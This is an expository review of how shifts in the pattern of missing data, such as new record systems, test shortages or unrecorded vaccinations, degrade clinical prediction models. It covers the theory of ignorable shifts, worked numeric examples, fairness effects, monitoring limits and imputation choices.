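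### When the shift is harmless in principle

Some missingness shifts leave the best prediction unchanged. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a model that receives the mask, if values are missing purely by chance or the missingness depends only on inputs that are never missing themselves. Call those inputs X_c. The probability of seeing a particular label, observed values and mask together is then

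p(Y, X_obs, M) = p(M | X_c) · p(Y, X_obs).

Dividing this expression by its sum over all labels gives the probability of the label given everything else. The factor p(M | X_c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves p(Y | X_obs). This result does not depend on the missingness mechanism, and it is the same for the target.

If we count the mask as an input, the missingness shift becomes a covariate shift. Some masks are more common in the target than in the source, but each combination of values and mask implies the same risk as before. For example, suppose one hospital tests everyone over 60 and another tests a random half of its patients. A model that is given each patient's age and either the test result or the fact that there is none should make the same prediction for the same record in both hospitals.

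This is reassuring only under two conditions. First, the model must be flexible enough to represent the best prediction for every mask. A model that is too simple fits some masks at the expense of others, and the best overall fit depends on which masks are common. The standard remedy is to reweight the training examples by q/p, so that records typical of the target count for more. Second, the records that occur in the target must also occur in the source. The hospital that tests only patients over 60 has no data on how to read a positive result in a 40-year-old, and reweighting cannot create it.

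*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (2024) notes in an appendix that the best predictor's accuracy can change even when the predictor itself stays the same. If results of the test in the first example go missing purely by chance, the best possible accuracy falls from 77% with 10% missing to 65% with 50% missing, because the model can only guess for patients who have no result. The model may then no longer be good enough to use, even though it is still the best available.

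### The theorem on ignorable shifts

*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* restates the result in terms of ignorable missingness, which covers more cases. Missingness may depend on a value that is sometimes missing, as long as it depends on that value only when it is recorded. For instance, a doctor might decide whether to order a scan based on a blood test, and decide at random when there is no blood test.

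In the paper, a missingness shift is ignorable if the missingness is ignorable in both the source and the target. According to its theorem, only an ignorable shift guarantees that the Bayes predictor for every mask stays the same from source to target.

The proof is short. Written as an integral, the Bayes predictor for a mask m is

f̃_m(x_obs) = ∫ f*(x_obs, x_mis) · p(x_mis | x_obs, m) dx_mis.

A missingness shift does not affect f*, the function for complete inputs, so it can change the prediction only through the second factor. By Bayes' rule,

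p(x_mis | x_obs, m) = p(x_mis | x_obs) · p(m | x_obs, x_mis) / p(m | x_obs).

The first term on the right depends only on the complete data, so it is the same in both settings. The fraction measures how much information the mask gives about the missing values. If missingness is ignorable, the fraction is 1 and the mechanism disappears from the formula. Otherwise the fraction depends on the mechanism, so changing the mechanism generally changes the prediction.

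The average risk among patients without a recorded weight can depend on what fraction of them are heavy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients are heavy and have a 30% risk of some disease, while the other half have a 10% risk. In the source data, 60% of heavy patients and 20% of the others refuse to be weighed. Three quarters of the patients without a recorded weight are therefore heavy, and their average risk is 25%. In the target data, weights are missing only because the scale is broken on some days, so half of the patients without a recorded weight are heavy and their average risk is 20%. A model trained on the source data still predicts 25% for them, which is too high.

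The predictors sometimes carry over even without a guarantee. For example, if the staff in the target setting persuade half of those who would have refused, 30% of heavy patients and 10% of the others have no recorded weight. Missingness is MNAR in both settings and half as common in the second, but three quarters of the patients without a weight are still heavy, so 25% is still the right prediction. The prediction depends on how missingness varies with the hidden value, and heavy patients are still three times as likely as the others to have no recorded weight.

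Predictions for patients with a recorded weight are right in all three settings. If missingness depends only on the inputs, a complete record already contains everything that influenced the mask, so the mask adds no information about the label. Missingness that depends only on the inputs therefore tends to be less dangerous than missingness that depends on the label.

Statisticians often recommend methods such as multiple imputation for robust prediction because they estimate f* without bias when missingness is ignorable. But the theorem implies that, in that case, any method that finds the source's Bayes predictors will also do well in the target, including a simple fill followed by a flexible learner, at least with unlimited data. If missingness is not ignorable, methods that assume it is are biased too.

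### Missingness that depends on the label

In the first example, missingness depends on the diagnosis itself. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* shows in a corollary that a shift cannot be ignorable if missingness in the target domain depends on Y even when all the inputs are known, and the mechanism differs from the one in the source domain. This is because Y, here the diagnosis, is unknown at prediction time, so the mask depends on something unobserved even if the rest of the record is complete.

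The corollary applies only if the target has this dependence. If only the source has it, an analyst may still be able to work out the right predictor. At the first hospital, for example, 80% of the tested ill patients and 20% of the tested healthy patients had a positive result. These are the test's true rates of positive results for each group, because the doctors' decisions depended on the diagnosis and on nothing else that affects the result. Combined with the known 50% rate of illness, they give a risk of 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, which are the correct predictions for the hospital that tests everyone.

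The training data therefore contained enough information to reach 80% accuracy there, although the best rule for the training hospital reached only 50%. Ordinary training would not produce the better rule, because the corrected probabilities predict worse at the training hospital.

Reweighting does not help with these shifts. It changes how much each training record counts and assumes that a given record implies the same risk in both places. Stokes and colleagues show that this assumption fails under an MNAR shift, because the shift also changes the distribution of the outcome given the observed data. If a positive result implies a 95% risk in the training data but an 80% risk where the model is used, weighting records by type cannot correct the difference.

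### When a missing value looks like a zero

Often, unlike in the cases so far, the model can't tell which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public health data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received a vaccine. Many had probably got it at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and it was never added to the provider's records. In those records, they look the same as people who were never vaccinated.

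The same problem arises in surveys, when respondents wrongly answer "no", and in single-cell RNA sequencing, a method that counts the active genes in a cell but misses many and reports them as zero. The model receives X_j when the value is present and 0 when it is missing, but it does not receive M. The problem is worst when genuine zeros are common. In a continuous measurement, an exact zero usually indicates a missing value.

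When missing values are not marked as missing, even completely random missingness can break a model if its rate changes. Suppose that 80% of patients are vaccinated, that the disease is severe in 2% of vaccinated and 8% of unvaccinated patients, and that the records include a random half of the vaccinations. Of every 100 patients, 60 have no vaccination on record. Of these, 40 are in fact vaccinated and 20 are not, so their average risk is 4%. The hospital then adds a question about vaccination to its intake form, which makes the records complete. Now all patients without a recorded vaccination are unvaccinated and have a risk of 8%, but a model trained on the old records would still predict a risk of 4%.

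If the old records had marked each vaccination as "yes", "no" or "unknown", this shift would have been ignorable. Zhou and colleagues show that without those marks it is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, and the model has to adapt. They illustrate the harm with two examples of linear models.

#### Redundant features

Two inputs are copies of the same hidden quantity Z, and the label is Z plus noise:

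X₁ = Z, X₂ = Z, Y = Z + noise.

All variables average zero. In the source, X₁ is missing with probability 1 − ε and X₂ with probability ε, where ε is small. In the target, the two rates are swapped. Missing values appear as zeros. The best linear predictor in the source has the weights

ε / (1 − ε + ε²) for X₁ and (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε²) for X₂,

and the best one in the target has the same weights the other way round. With ε = 0.1, the source weights are about 0.11 and 0.99, so the model relies almost entirely on X₂. In the target, X₂ is a zero nine times out of ten. The source model's predictions there reduce the squared error by only 27% of Z's variance, compared with 90% for the best linear model.

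As ε approaches zero, the source model puts all its weight on an input that is always missing in the target. It then predicts zero, the average label, for every target example, even though the other copy of Z is available for nearly all of them.

#### Confounded features

The second example shows that a model can do much worse than guessing. The inputs and label are

X₁ = ν₁, X₂ = aX₁ + ν₂, Y = bX₁ + cX₂ + ν₃,

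where the ν terms are independent noise with variance 1. Nothing is missing in the source, so the best linear model learns the true weights b and c. In the target, X₁ is always missing and appears as zero.

Take b = 3, c = 1 and a = −3. Then X₂ contains −3X₁, which exactly cancels the 3X₁ in the label, so Y = ν₂ + ν₃, with a variance of 2. When both inputs are present, the model performs the same cancellation. When X₁ is replaced by zero, the model's prediction is just X₂, and its error is 3X₁ + ν₃. This error has a variance of 10, five times that from guessing the average. The best weight on X₂ for the target data is 0.1, which gives an error variance of 1.9.

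In general, if a = −b/c, the ratio of the source model's error to the error from guessing the average is

(b² + 1) / (c² + 1),

which can be as large as one likes. An analyst would probably notice an input that is zero for every patient, and could refit the model with X₂ only. The example shows how bad things can get if nobody does.

#### Flexible models

Both results are for linear models, which can't treat a zero differently from other values. Zhou and colleagues also ran versions of the two examples with a yes/no X₁ and with the missingness rates of 10% and 90% swapped between source and target. They report the squared error in the target as a share of the label's variance, so always guessing the average label gives an error of 1.

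| Model | Redundant features | Confounded features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on the source | 1.259 | 1.103 |
| Linear, trained on the target | 0.178 | 0.206 |
| Boosted trees, trained on the source | 0.166 | 0.475 |
| Boosted trees, trained on the target | 0.166 | 0.200 |

Boosted trees lost no performance with redundant features, presumably because they can learn that a "yes" in either input is enough. With confounded features, their error more than doubled. A flexible model therefore offers some protection against unmarked missing values, but not reliable protection. The figures are better read as a ranking than as exact sizes, because the paper's stated noise level would keep even a perfect model's score with redundant features at 0.8 or above. Linear models also have a correction formula, which needs only unlabelled data from the target.

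### Predicting with or without the mask

An analyst who expects the mechanism to change might prefer a model that ignores the mask. Such a model predicts P(Y | X_obs), which Catoire and colleagues call the missingness-unconditional probability. They call P(Y | X_obs, M), which also conditions on the mask, the missingness-conditional probability.

The two are the same whenever the mask gives no information about Y beyond the observed values, as under ignorable missingness. For patients with complete records, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the completeness of the record gives no information about Y once all the inputs are known. This condition holds for the patients who avoid the scale but not for the accident patients who cannot name their drugs.

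For the test in the first example, the missingness-unconditional risks are 80% after a positive result, 20% after a negative one and 50% for untested patients. If the model tosses a coin when the risk is exactly 50%, the two targets lead to these accuracies:

| Who has no test result | Using the mask | Ignoring the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the healthy, none of the ill (as in training) | 90% | 68% |
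| Nobody | 50% | 80% |
| A random 40% of all patients | 50% | 68% |
| 80% of the ill, none of the healthy | 10% | 68% |

A model that ignores the mask (the record of which values are missing) does 22 percentage points worse than one that uses it if the pattern of missingness stays the same, but 18 to 58 points better if the pattern changes. Catoire and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. They note that a missingness shift doesn't affect the missingness-unconditional probability, but may distort the evidence in the mask enough to cancel the gain from using it.

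The model that ignores the mask is unaffected by the change in missingness, but it can still be inaccurate for some groups. At the training hospital, it predicts a 50% risk for untested patients, although all of them are healthy.

A less obvious problem is that the missingness-unconditional probability can be impossible to learn. Training data always includes the mask along with the values, so a model can estimate P(Y | X_obs, M) directly under any mechanism. But P(Y | X_obs) is an average over everyone with those values, whether or not anyone recorded them. Estimating the general risk at a cholesterol of 7 would require the outcomes of untested patients with a cholesterol of 7, and nobody knows who they are. An analyst therefore has to make an assumption, such as MAR. In the first example, the probability could be learned because testing depended only on the diagnosis. If the doctors had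 instead skipped the test whenever they expected a negative result, the tested patients would have given the wrong error rates, and nobody could have detected this from the records.

There is little evidence on this trade-off. Catoire and colleagues simulated five missingness mechanisms but did not simulate a shift. The two targets coincided under two of the mechanisms, and the best prediction with the mask had a lower error under the other three.

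They also compared methods on 678 accident victims in Bordeaux, of whom 21.7% had severe injuries. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Separate models for each mask scored 0.165, and multiple imputation without indicators scored 0.228. They take this as a sign that the mask is informative. But predicting 21.7% for everybody would score 0.170, which is better than multiple imputation, so the comparison may mainly show that the model used with multiple imputation fitted badly.

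The same data show how hard it is to guess what a missing value means. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip measuring blood oxygen when a patient does not look badly hurt, but in Bordeaux, information on low blood oxygen was missing for 33% of the severely injured and only 14% of the others.

### How much harm to expect

MNAR data are not always a disaster for a predictive model. Let f̃ be the source's Bayes predictor and g̃ the target's. The extra squared error from using f̃ in the target is exactly

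E_q[(f̃_M(X_obs) − g̃_M(X_obs))²],

the average squared gap between the two predictions over the records that occur in the target. For this to be large, the mask has to add a lot to the prediction in at least one of the settings, and its meaning has to change a lot between them. In the first example, the extra error is 0.07 if everyone gets the test, 0.14 if tests are missing at random and 0.55 if the pattern reverses. For comparison, giving everybody a risk of 50% produces a total error of 0.25.

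That example is extreme. Suppose instead that the training hospital fails to test 50% of healthy patients and 30% of ill ones. The risk of illness is then 85% after a positive result, 26% after a negative one and 38% without a test. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies only patients who test positive as ill. Its accuracy is 80% if everyone is tested and 68% if a random 40% of results are missing, and both are the best possible. Even if the pattern reverses, so that 30% of healthy patients and 50% of ill ones go untested, its accuracy is 63%, compared with a best possible 73%. Missingness still depends on the diagnosis in this example, and the model's probabilities are slightly off, but most of its decisions are right.

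In simulations in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, a shift raised the Bayes predictor's error only slightly when missingness depended on the missing values themselves. When missingness depended on the label, models that exploited it often ended up worse than guessing the average. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) is therefore too sweeping in stating that models which learn the distribution of the masks can hardly generalise when it shifts. Whether they can depends on what the missing values indicate in the source and target data.

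A small average harm can hide a large one for some patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) studied conformal prediction, which gives a range of possible answers meant to include the true one at a chosen rate. On a collection of hospital data, the ranges included the true answer for 90% of patients overall, but for only 82% of a group with few missing values.

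## What changes missingness in practice, whom it harms and whether it is noticed

A missingness shift can begin with a clerical decision. Zhou and colleagues imagine an intake form that gains a question about vaccination. The share of adults with a vaccination on file, 40.5% in their data, could then double within days without any change in people's health. The people who redesign the form may not know that a prediction model uses the answer.

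### New record systems

New software can affect every input at once. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied a Boston hospital that replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008. They trained models to predict which patients would die in intensive care, using 181 laboratory results and vital signs from each patient's first 24 hours there. For every input, the models also received an indicator of whether it was missing and the time since it was last measured.

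The old system stored heart rate under code 211, and the new one stored it under code 220045. For a patient admitted in 2009, the column for code 211 is therefore empty, as if nobody had taken their heart rate. The measurements are in the column for code 220045, which was empty for all patients before the change.

Nestor and colleagues tested the models on each year from 2003, training them each time on all earlier years. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year and any later one.

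| Model | Largest fall, original codes | Largest fall, grouped inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The researchers used expert knowledge to group the 181 codes into 68 clinical quantities, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. Grouping removed most of the performance loss for every model except the LSTM. This suggests that the emptied columns did more damage than any change in patients or treatments. With the original codes, most models did not recover quickly even as records from the new system accumulated. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years.

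*Impact of Dedicated Nurse Time* describes a smaller case at a clinic that switched record systems in October 2018. The share of diabetes patients whose records met every quality target fell from 40.0% to 24.6%, then returned to 40.6% after a nurse began working through the patient list. The study attributes the changes to documentation and reporting. A model using these records as inputs could not have distinguished worse documentation from worse care.

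### Cost, guidelines and shortages

Prices influence who gets a check-up. *Collecting data when missingness is unknown* (Wu, Dahlem and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that lower copayments, the part of a bill that patients pay themselves, had a sizable effect on how much some groups used health care. It also mentions an American insurer that offers free yearly home visits. When the price of a check-up falls, a missing result becomes weaker evidence that the patient could not afford one. The paper does not report how such a change affected a model in use.

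Guidelines can make values missing more or less often. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* warns that new screening rules may reduce the number of laboratory values that a model relies on heavily, and may make other tests common that the model rarely saw in training. Catoire and colleagues raise a similar possibility for accident victims, where a measurement that staff now take selectively could become routine.

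Evidence of harm comes from seven hospitals in Toronto. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients to build a neural network that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. During the study, one hospital began doing fewer BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, which help rule out blood clots, though the paper gives conflicting dates for the two changes. After the change in BNP testing, the network's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental or neurodevelopmental disorders. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and by 0.11 for those with cancers.

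These are some of the worst-affected groups, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the tests from that of other changes at the hospital over the same years. The published margins of error also appear to cover only variation between training runs, not variation from sampling different patients. Even so, falls of this size would make the model much less useful for these patients.

Supply shortages can keep doctors from ordering tests they want. In June 2024, the company Becton Dickinson announced a shortage of the bottles that many American hospitals use for blood cultures, which detect bacteria in the blood. Hudson, Rodriguez Nava and colleagues (2025), in *Effective mitigation of blood culture bottle shortage with diagnostic stewardship interventions*, report that the company expected to supply half the usual number. According to *Lessons learned from a diagnostic stewardship intervention*,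 federal agencies recommended measures to save bottles for the patients at highest risk. Professional societies recommend two or three sets of cultures when doctors suspect an infection, but one large academic hospital allowed only one set per patient every 24 hours for six months, according to Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues (2026) in *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage*. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* links the restrictions at another hospital to fewer orders and later testing.

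These studies are not about prediction models, but a model trained before the shortage would probably predict too low a risk during it, for both tested and untested patients. Before the shortage, patients without a blood culture were usually those whose doctors did not suspect a bloodstream infection. If hospitals then stop testing patients when suspicion is only moderate, those patients move into the untested group. Their risk is higher than the untested group's average but lower than the tested group's, so the average risk rises in both groups, even if the total number of infections stays the same.

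Staff shortages can also cause missing values. *Extracting relevant predictive variables for COVID-19 severity prognosis*, which used data from the first wave of the pandemic in Spain, discarded 14 inputs, including troponin (a marker of heart damage) and several blood-gas measurements, because at least 60% of their values were missing. The study attributes this largely to a lack of personnel and resources, since the doctors on the research team were also treating the patients. Outside a crisis, a missing troponin value is more likely to mean that a doctor saw no need for the test.

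### The curse of knowing

A prediction model can change the missingness mechanism, which Groenwold calls "the curse of knowing". Learning that a cholesterol test matters to the model changes whom doctors test. A missing value then no longer reflects the same judgement as in the training data, so its predictive value changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor suspects heart trouble in 200 of 1,000 patients and tests only those. Of the 200, 30% fall ill, compared with 5% of the other 800. A model that uses only whether a patient was tested will predict 30% for tested patients and 5% for untested ones, and will be right on average. Now the doctor gets a score chart with a line for cholesterol and starts testing everyone to fill it in. The model then predicts 30% for all 1,000 patients, although their average risk is 10%. A model that also used the test results would make a smaller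 error, but it would still have learned from a group that the doctor selected.

Groenwold expects this problem mainly when doctors can see the model's inputs, as on a score chart. If the model runs inside the record system and only flags high-risk patients, doctors may not know its inputs and may keep testing as before. This protection is fragile because it depends on doctors not knowing how the model works, and hospitals may be unwilling or unable to keep that from them. An alert can also change testing directly. A doctor who sees one may order a lactate test, and if the model uses the order as a sign of danger, its next score will be higher.

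Groenwold offers an argument and a simulation, but no case from practice. The closest documented parallel is in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of models that predict death around the time of surgery. Anaesthesiologists use the ASA score to rate patients' general health before an operation. When the pandemic began, they seemed to attach more importance to this score and recorded it more often, and they continued to do so for the rest of the study. The pandemic rather than a model prompted this change, but the change supports Groenwold's premise that clinicians record an input more often once they think it matters.

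### Groups with different gaps

A missing value can also mean different things for different people at the same time. American public agencies often hold the medical claims of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but not those of the privately insured. If a risk score counts past treatment for mental illness, a mother on Medicaid who had such treatment gets points for it, while a privately insured mother with the same history gets none because the agency's data show a zero for her.

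Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, analyse this problem for linear models. They write each recorded value as the true value multiplied by 1 or 0, where the chance of a 0 depends on the person's group. During training, the false zeros shrink the weight of the affected input and shift weight to inputs correlated with it. When the model is used, they also hide part of the risk in the group that has more of them.

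If all inputs raise the risk and tend to rise together, a program that selects only the highest-risk people will select too few from the group with more missing values. If the inputs have a strong enough negative correlation, it can select too many, though Akpinar and colleagues think this is uncommon in practice.

They tested the effect on birth records from an American county, using a model that predicts whether child protective services will remove a newborn from the family within three years. They trained one version on the original records and another after setting all mental and behavioural health inputs to zero for mothers without Medicaid. When the model selected up to 10% of families, the extra zeros caused it to select Medicaid families about 10% more often. Black families were also somewhat affected, because they were more often on Medicaid. The original records probably had similar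 gaps, so the full effect of under-reporting could be larger.

Leaving out the health inputs altogether did not solve the problem, because it reversed the effect for Medicaid families and selected considerably more Black families when the overall selection rate was below about 7%. In an experiment with criminal records, Akpinar and colleagues added false zeros to one group's number of prior offences and trained a model only on people with a nonzero number. This recovered the true weights but widened the gap between the groups, because the model still received the false zeros when it made predictions.

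How much these differences matter depends on what happens to the families the model selects. The county experiment was based on a program that offers selected families voluntary support, so the families who lose out may be those with private insurance. Other agencies use such scores to screen reports of child maltreatment, and a high score can lead to an investigation.

In hospitals, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, distinguish three reasons why gaps differ between groups:

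- Some groups have less access to care, for example because of their insurance, their working hours or the distance to a hospital.
- Guidelines may rely on research about other people. If a rule calls for a test only after symptoms that are typical of men, women with different symptoms will not get it.
- Doctors may order or record a test only when they expect an abnormal result, and the signs that raise their suspicion can differ between groups.

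Jeanselme and colleagues then examined 36,296 patients from the Boston hospital that Nestor and colleagues studied. On the first day in intensive care, Black patients had an average of 5.24 test orders and other patients 5.86. Women had fewer than men (5.54 against 6.03), and publicly insured patients fewer than privately insured ones (5.67 against 6.11). Differences in illness may explain some of these gaps. All these groups had almost the same number of different tests, about 41 of 67. A model that uses the latest value of each test would therefore have about equally complete records for every group, though the values may have been older for patients with fewer orders.

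How an analyst fills the remaining gaps can still matter a great deal. Jeanselme and colleagues predicted death within the following week and assumed that the hospital would give priority to the 30% of patients with the highest risk. The AUROC was 0.742 with chained-equation imputation and 0.738 when they added group membership to the imputation model, as some guidance recommends. An analyst would probably consider the two methods equivalent, but adding group membership halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap, to their disadvantage, in the share of high-risk patients whom the model missed.

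No single method was best for the minority group in every simulation. Missingness indicators helped when doctors ordered tests on suspicion, but did harm when values were missing because of poor access to care. This makes sense because, if a patient could not get a test, little can be inferred from its absence about what a doctor would have concluded.

Wu and colleagues consider a hospital or insurer that applies a finished model to a new population. Developers may have trained the model on carefully checked records, while the new population includes many people who rarely see a doctor and whose conditions are therefore recorded as zeros. Regulation may prevent the hospital from retraining the model. Wu and colleagues propose spending a fixed budget on checking some of these zeros, for instance by paying for check-ups. For each zero, their method estimates how much the prediction would change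 if the patient did have the condition, averaged over the other conditions that might also be missing. It then selects the most valuable checks that the budget allows.

They tested this on emergency-department records by hiding known conditions of 500 patients. Averaged over the course of data collection, the gain in AUROC exceeded that from random checks by 73.7% for predicting critical outcomes, 79.5% for transfers to intensive care and about 90% for return visits. The gaps were artificial, so these figures show how well the method finds valuable checks rather than how much a real hospital would gain.

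Filling gaps helps a model trained on fairly complete records, because it makes the new data more like the training data. For a model trained on records full of false zeros, the same checks would cause a missingness shift, like the new question on the intake form. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that additional data can make predictions worse if the model is inaccurate on complete data.

### Why the failure can go unnoticed

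Standard tests often hide the problem because analysts shuffle the records from all years before setting some aside for testing, so the training data include the new record system as well as the old one. Nestor and colleagues' random forest with the original codes had an AUROC of 0.82 when tested this way. When they trained it only on past years and tested it on the next year, the AUROC averaged 0.76 and varied far more from year to year. Most researchers who use these records could not have run the second test, because the public version conceals the dates to protect patients.

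A model's own measure of uncertainty may not give a warning either. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) examines what patient world models would need to get right. These models are meant to simulate how a patient's condition develops, possibly under different treatments. Subramanian tested a much simpler task with data from 165 people, some with Parkinson's disease, who walked while sensors measured the forces under their feet. A network was given 1.28 seconds of this data and had to predict the forces during a third of a second shortly afterwards.

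Subramanian used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty, running each network eight times on the same input with different random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the predictions varied. Subramanian then removed half of each input, either a continuous stretch of time or half of the sensor channels, and filled the gaps with averages from the training data. The table gives the results for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

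| Input | Normalised error | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.179 | 0.0295 |
| Half of the time steps missing | 0.608 | 0.0136 |
| Half of the channels missing | 0.652 | 0.0119 |

The error more than tripled while the apparent uncertainty fell by more than half, probably because the averages made the inputs more alike and less extreme, so the eight runs gave more similar results. Even with complete inputs, the uncertainty measure was poor, with an average rank correlation with the error of only 0.08. The gaps were artificial and unrelated to anyone's health. Subramanian tested no other way of estimating uncertainty, so the study shows only that one popular warning signal can fail.

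Monitoring the share of missing values for each input is simple and doesn't require knowing patients' outcomes. If 40% of the values were missing in training and nothing has changed, the share among 1,000 new patients will usually be within three percentage points of that, so a jump to 50% is very unlikely to be chance. This monitoring would have detected the change of record system in Boston almost at once, because the old heart-rate column became empty. It could also detect a shortage of tests or a form that staff have stopped filling in. Tracking each ward and patient group separately can reveal changes that cancel out in the total.

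But the missing rate can change without harming the predictions, as when half of the patients who used to refuse the scale agree to use it. The vaccination records have no missing rate to monitor, because a missing record looks the same as no vaccination. If 40% of patients have a vaccination on file, perhaps 40% are vaccinated and the records are complete, or 80% are vaccinated and half the records are missing. Zhou and colleagues show that it is generally impossible to tell which is true from the data alone. They discovered the gap in the records by comparing them with public health figures.

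The most serious limit is that the reason for missing values can change while their rate stays the same. In the earlier example, the drug field is empty for 240 of 1,000 patients because accident victims cannot name the drugs they take. A model that uses only this field predicts a risk of 67% for these patients and 5% for the rest. If the hospital then starts to retrieve prescriptions automatically and the connection fails for a random 24% of patients, the field is still empty for 240 in 1,000, but their risk is now 20%, the same as everybody else's.

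The monitor shows 24% before and after the change. The model also still assigns a risk of 67% to 240 patients and 5% to 760, so its average prediction is still 20%, which is the true injury rate. But its average squared error rises from 0.091 to 0.229, which is worse than the 0.16 it would get by predicting 20% for everyone. A monitor without outcomes can track only P(X_obs, M), and the change is in P(Y | X_obs, M).

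More sophisticated monitors can miss the same kind of change if they don't use outcomes. Subasri and colleagues compare the distribution of a model's predictions for new patients with the distribution for earlier patients. This method detected the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, but it would miss the change in the drug example, where the two distributions would be identical. It also found no overall shift for the COVID-19 pandemic, although a version that used two-week windows found one in April 2020.

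Once outcomes are known, comparing predicted and actual risks separately for patients with and without each input would reveal the problem. In the drug example, this would show that 20% of the patients with an empty field had an injury instead of the predicted 67%. A brain scan can supply that outcome within hours, but for the newborns in the county records it takes up to three years. Until then, the most direct way to learn why values are missing is to ask the staff who enter them.

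## Imputation as a cause and as a remedy

Analysts usually cannot control why values go missing, but they can choose how to fill them in. That choice affects how much a model can learn from which values are missing, and therefore how badly it fails when the reasons for missing values change. Some imputation methods cause this problem, while others reduce it but usually have drawbacks.

### What each fill lets a model learn

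In the earlier hospital example, doctors test all 500 ill patients but only 100 of the 500 healthy ones, with a test that is right 80% of the time. Of the 600 results, 420 are positive, and 400 of those come from ill patients.

If the analyst fills the gaps with a constant such as −999, the model learns that −999 means "healthy". If the analyst instead gives each untested patient a result drawn at random from the 600 real ones, about 280 of the 400 untested patients get a positive result and 120 a negative one. In the completed records, 57% of patients with a positive result (400 of 700) and 33% of those with a negative result (100 of 300) are ill. The model can no longer identify the untested patients, so it has to rely on the test results, although it underestimates how strongly the results predict illness.

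The analyst could also draw the imputed values only from the results of healthy patients, 20% of which are positive. The estimated risk of illness is then 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, which is correct for a population that is half ill. The method works because the untested patients at this hospital are healthy.

The table shows each model's accuracy at hospitals with different testing habits when missing values are imputed the same way as in training.

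| Who has no test result | Constant | Draw from all results | Draw from healthy patients' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the healthy, none of the ill (as in training) | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Nobody | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| A random 40% of all patients | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| 80% of the ill, none of the healthy | 10% | 76% | 56% |

Both kinds of random draw are less accurate than the constant at the training hospital and much more accurate everywhere else. Drawing from healthy patients looks better than the other kind until the last row, where the hospital's untested patients are ill. The method relies on the assumption that untested patients are healthy, so it makes most of these patients look well.

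With continuous measurements, an analyst can also estimate each missing value from the other inputs, for example cholesterol from age. Filling in this conditional mean makes missingness harder to detect than filling in a constant, because no single cholesterol value marks a patient as untested. A tree would have to check whether cholesterol and age fit the formula together, which takes many splits and a lot of data. A flexible model with unlimited data could still recover the mask, as Le Morvan and colleagues proved.

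Conditional means also vary too little. If the correlation between age and cholesterol is 0.5, the estimates have only half the standard deviation of real values. Very high and very low values are then almost always real measurements, which gives the model another clue about which values were missing. Adding a random error to each estimate, typically as large as the formula's errors for measured patients, restores the spread. If the formula and the errors are realistic, filled-in values look like measured ones from patients with the same other inputs. A random draw that ignores age would give too many 20-year-olds the cholesterol of a 70-year-old.

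### A test with artificial hospital records

Gillies, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating the Consequences of Learning Missingness Patterns in Early Warning Systems*, tested these ideas on simulated patients. To generate the patients, they built a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild the records from them. Once trained, it can turn random numbers into new patient records. The researchers adapted its training objective to handle the many gaps in hospital records. The simulated patients had no missing values, so the researchers could delete values by any rule and test a model on the same patients under several rules.

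The missing rates come from real records at the University of Michigan. An "event" in these records was a death, a cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or the emergency use of drugs that support blood pressure. The table compares patients at the time of their event with patients who had no event at the time a standard warning score rated them most ill.

| Input | Missing, no event | Missing, event |
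|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 67% | 25% |
| Magnesium | 53% | 15% |
| Albumin | 41% | 12% |
| Potassium | 12% | 2% |
| Heart rate | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In one simulation, the researchers halved these rates for the training data. They tested each model on four versions of the test data: one with the same missing rates as the training data, one with twice as many missing values, one with equal missing rates for patients with and without an event, and one with nothing missing. The models were XGBoost (a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees), a random forest, and logistic regression with and without missing indicators.

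The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of events that it catches. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a model that guesses at random has an area of about the event rate.

When every gap was filled with an extreme value, XGBoost scored 0.62 if the missing rates were the same as in training, but 0.20 if the rates no longer differed between patients with and without an event. The random forest fell from 0.45 to 0.25. In a second simulation, the missing rates in the training data were only a quarter of the hospital's. The same change in the test data then lowered XGBoost's score from 0.50 to 0.23 and the random forest's from 0.31 to 0.26. Having fewer gaps in training reduced the loss by about 0.15 for both models, but XGBoost's score still fell by more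 than half.

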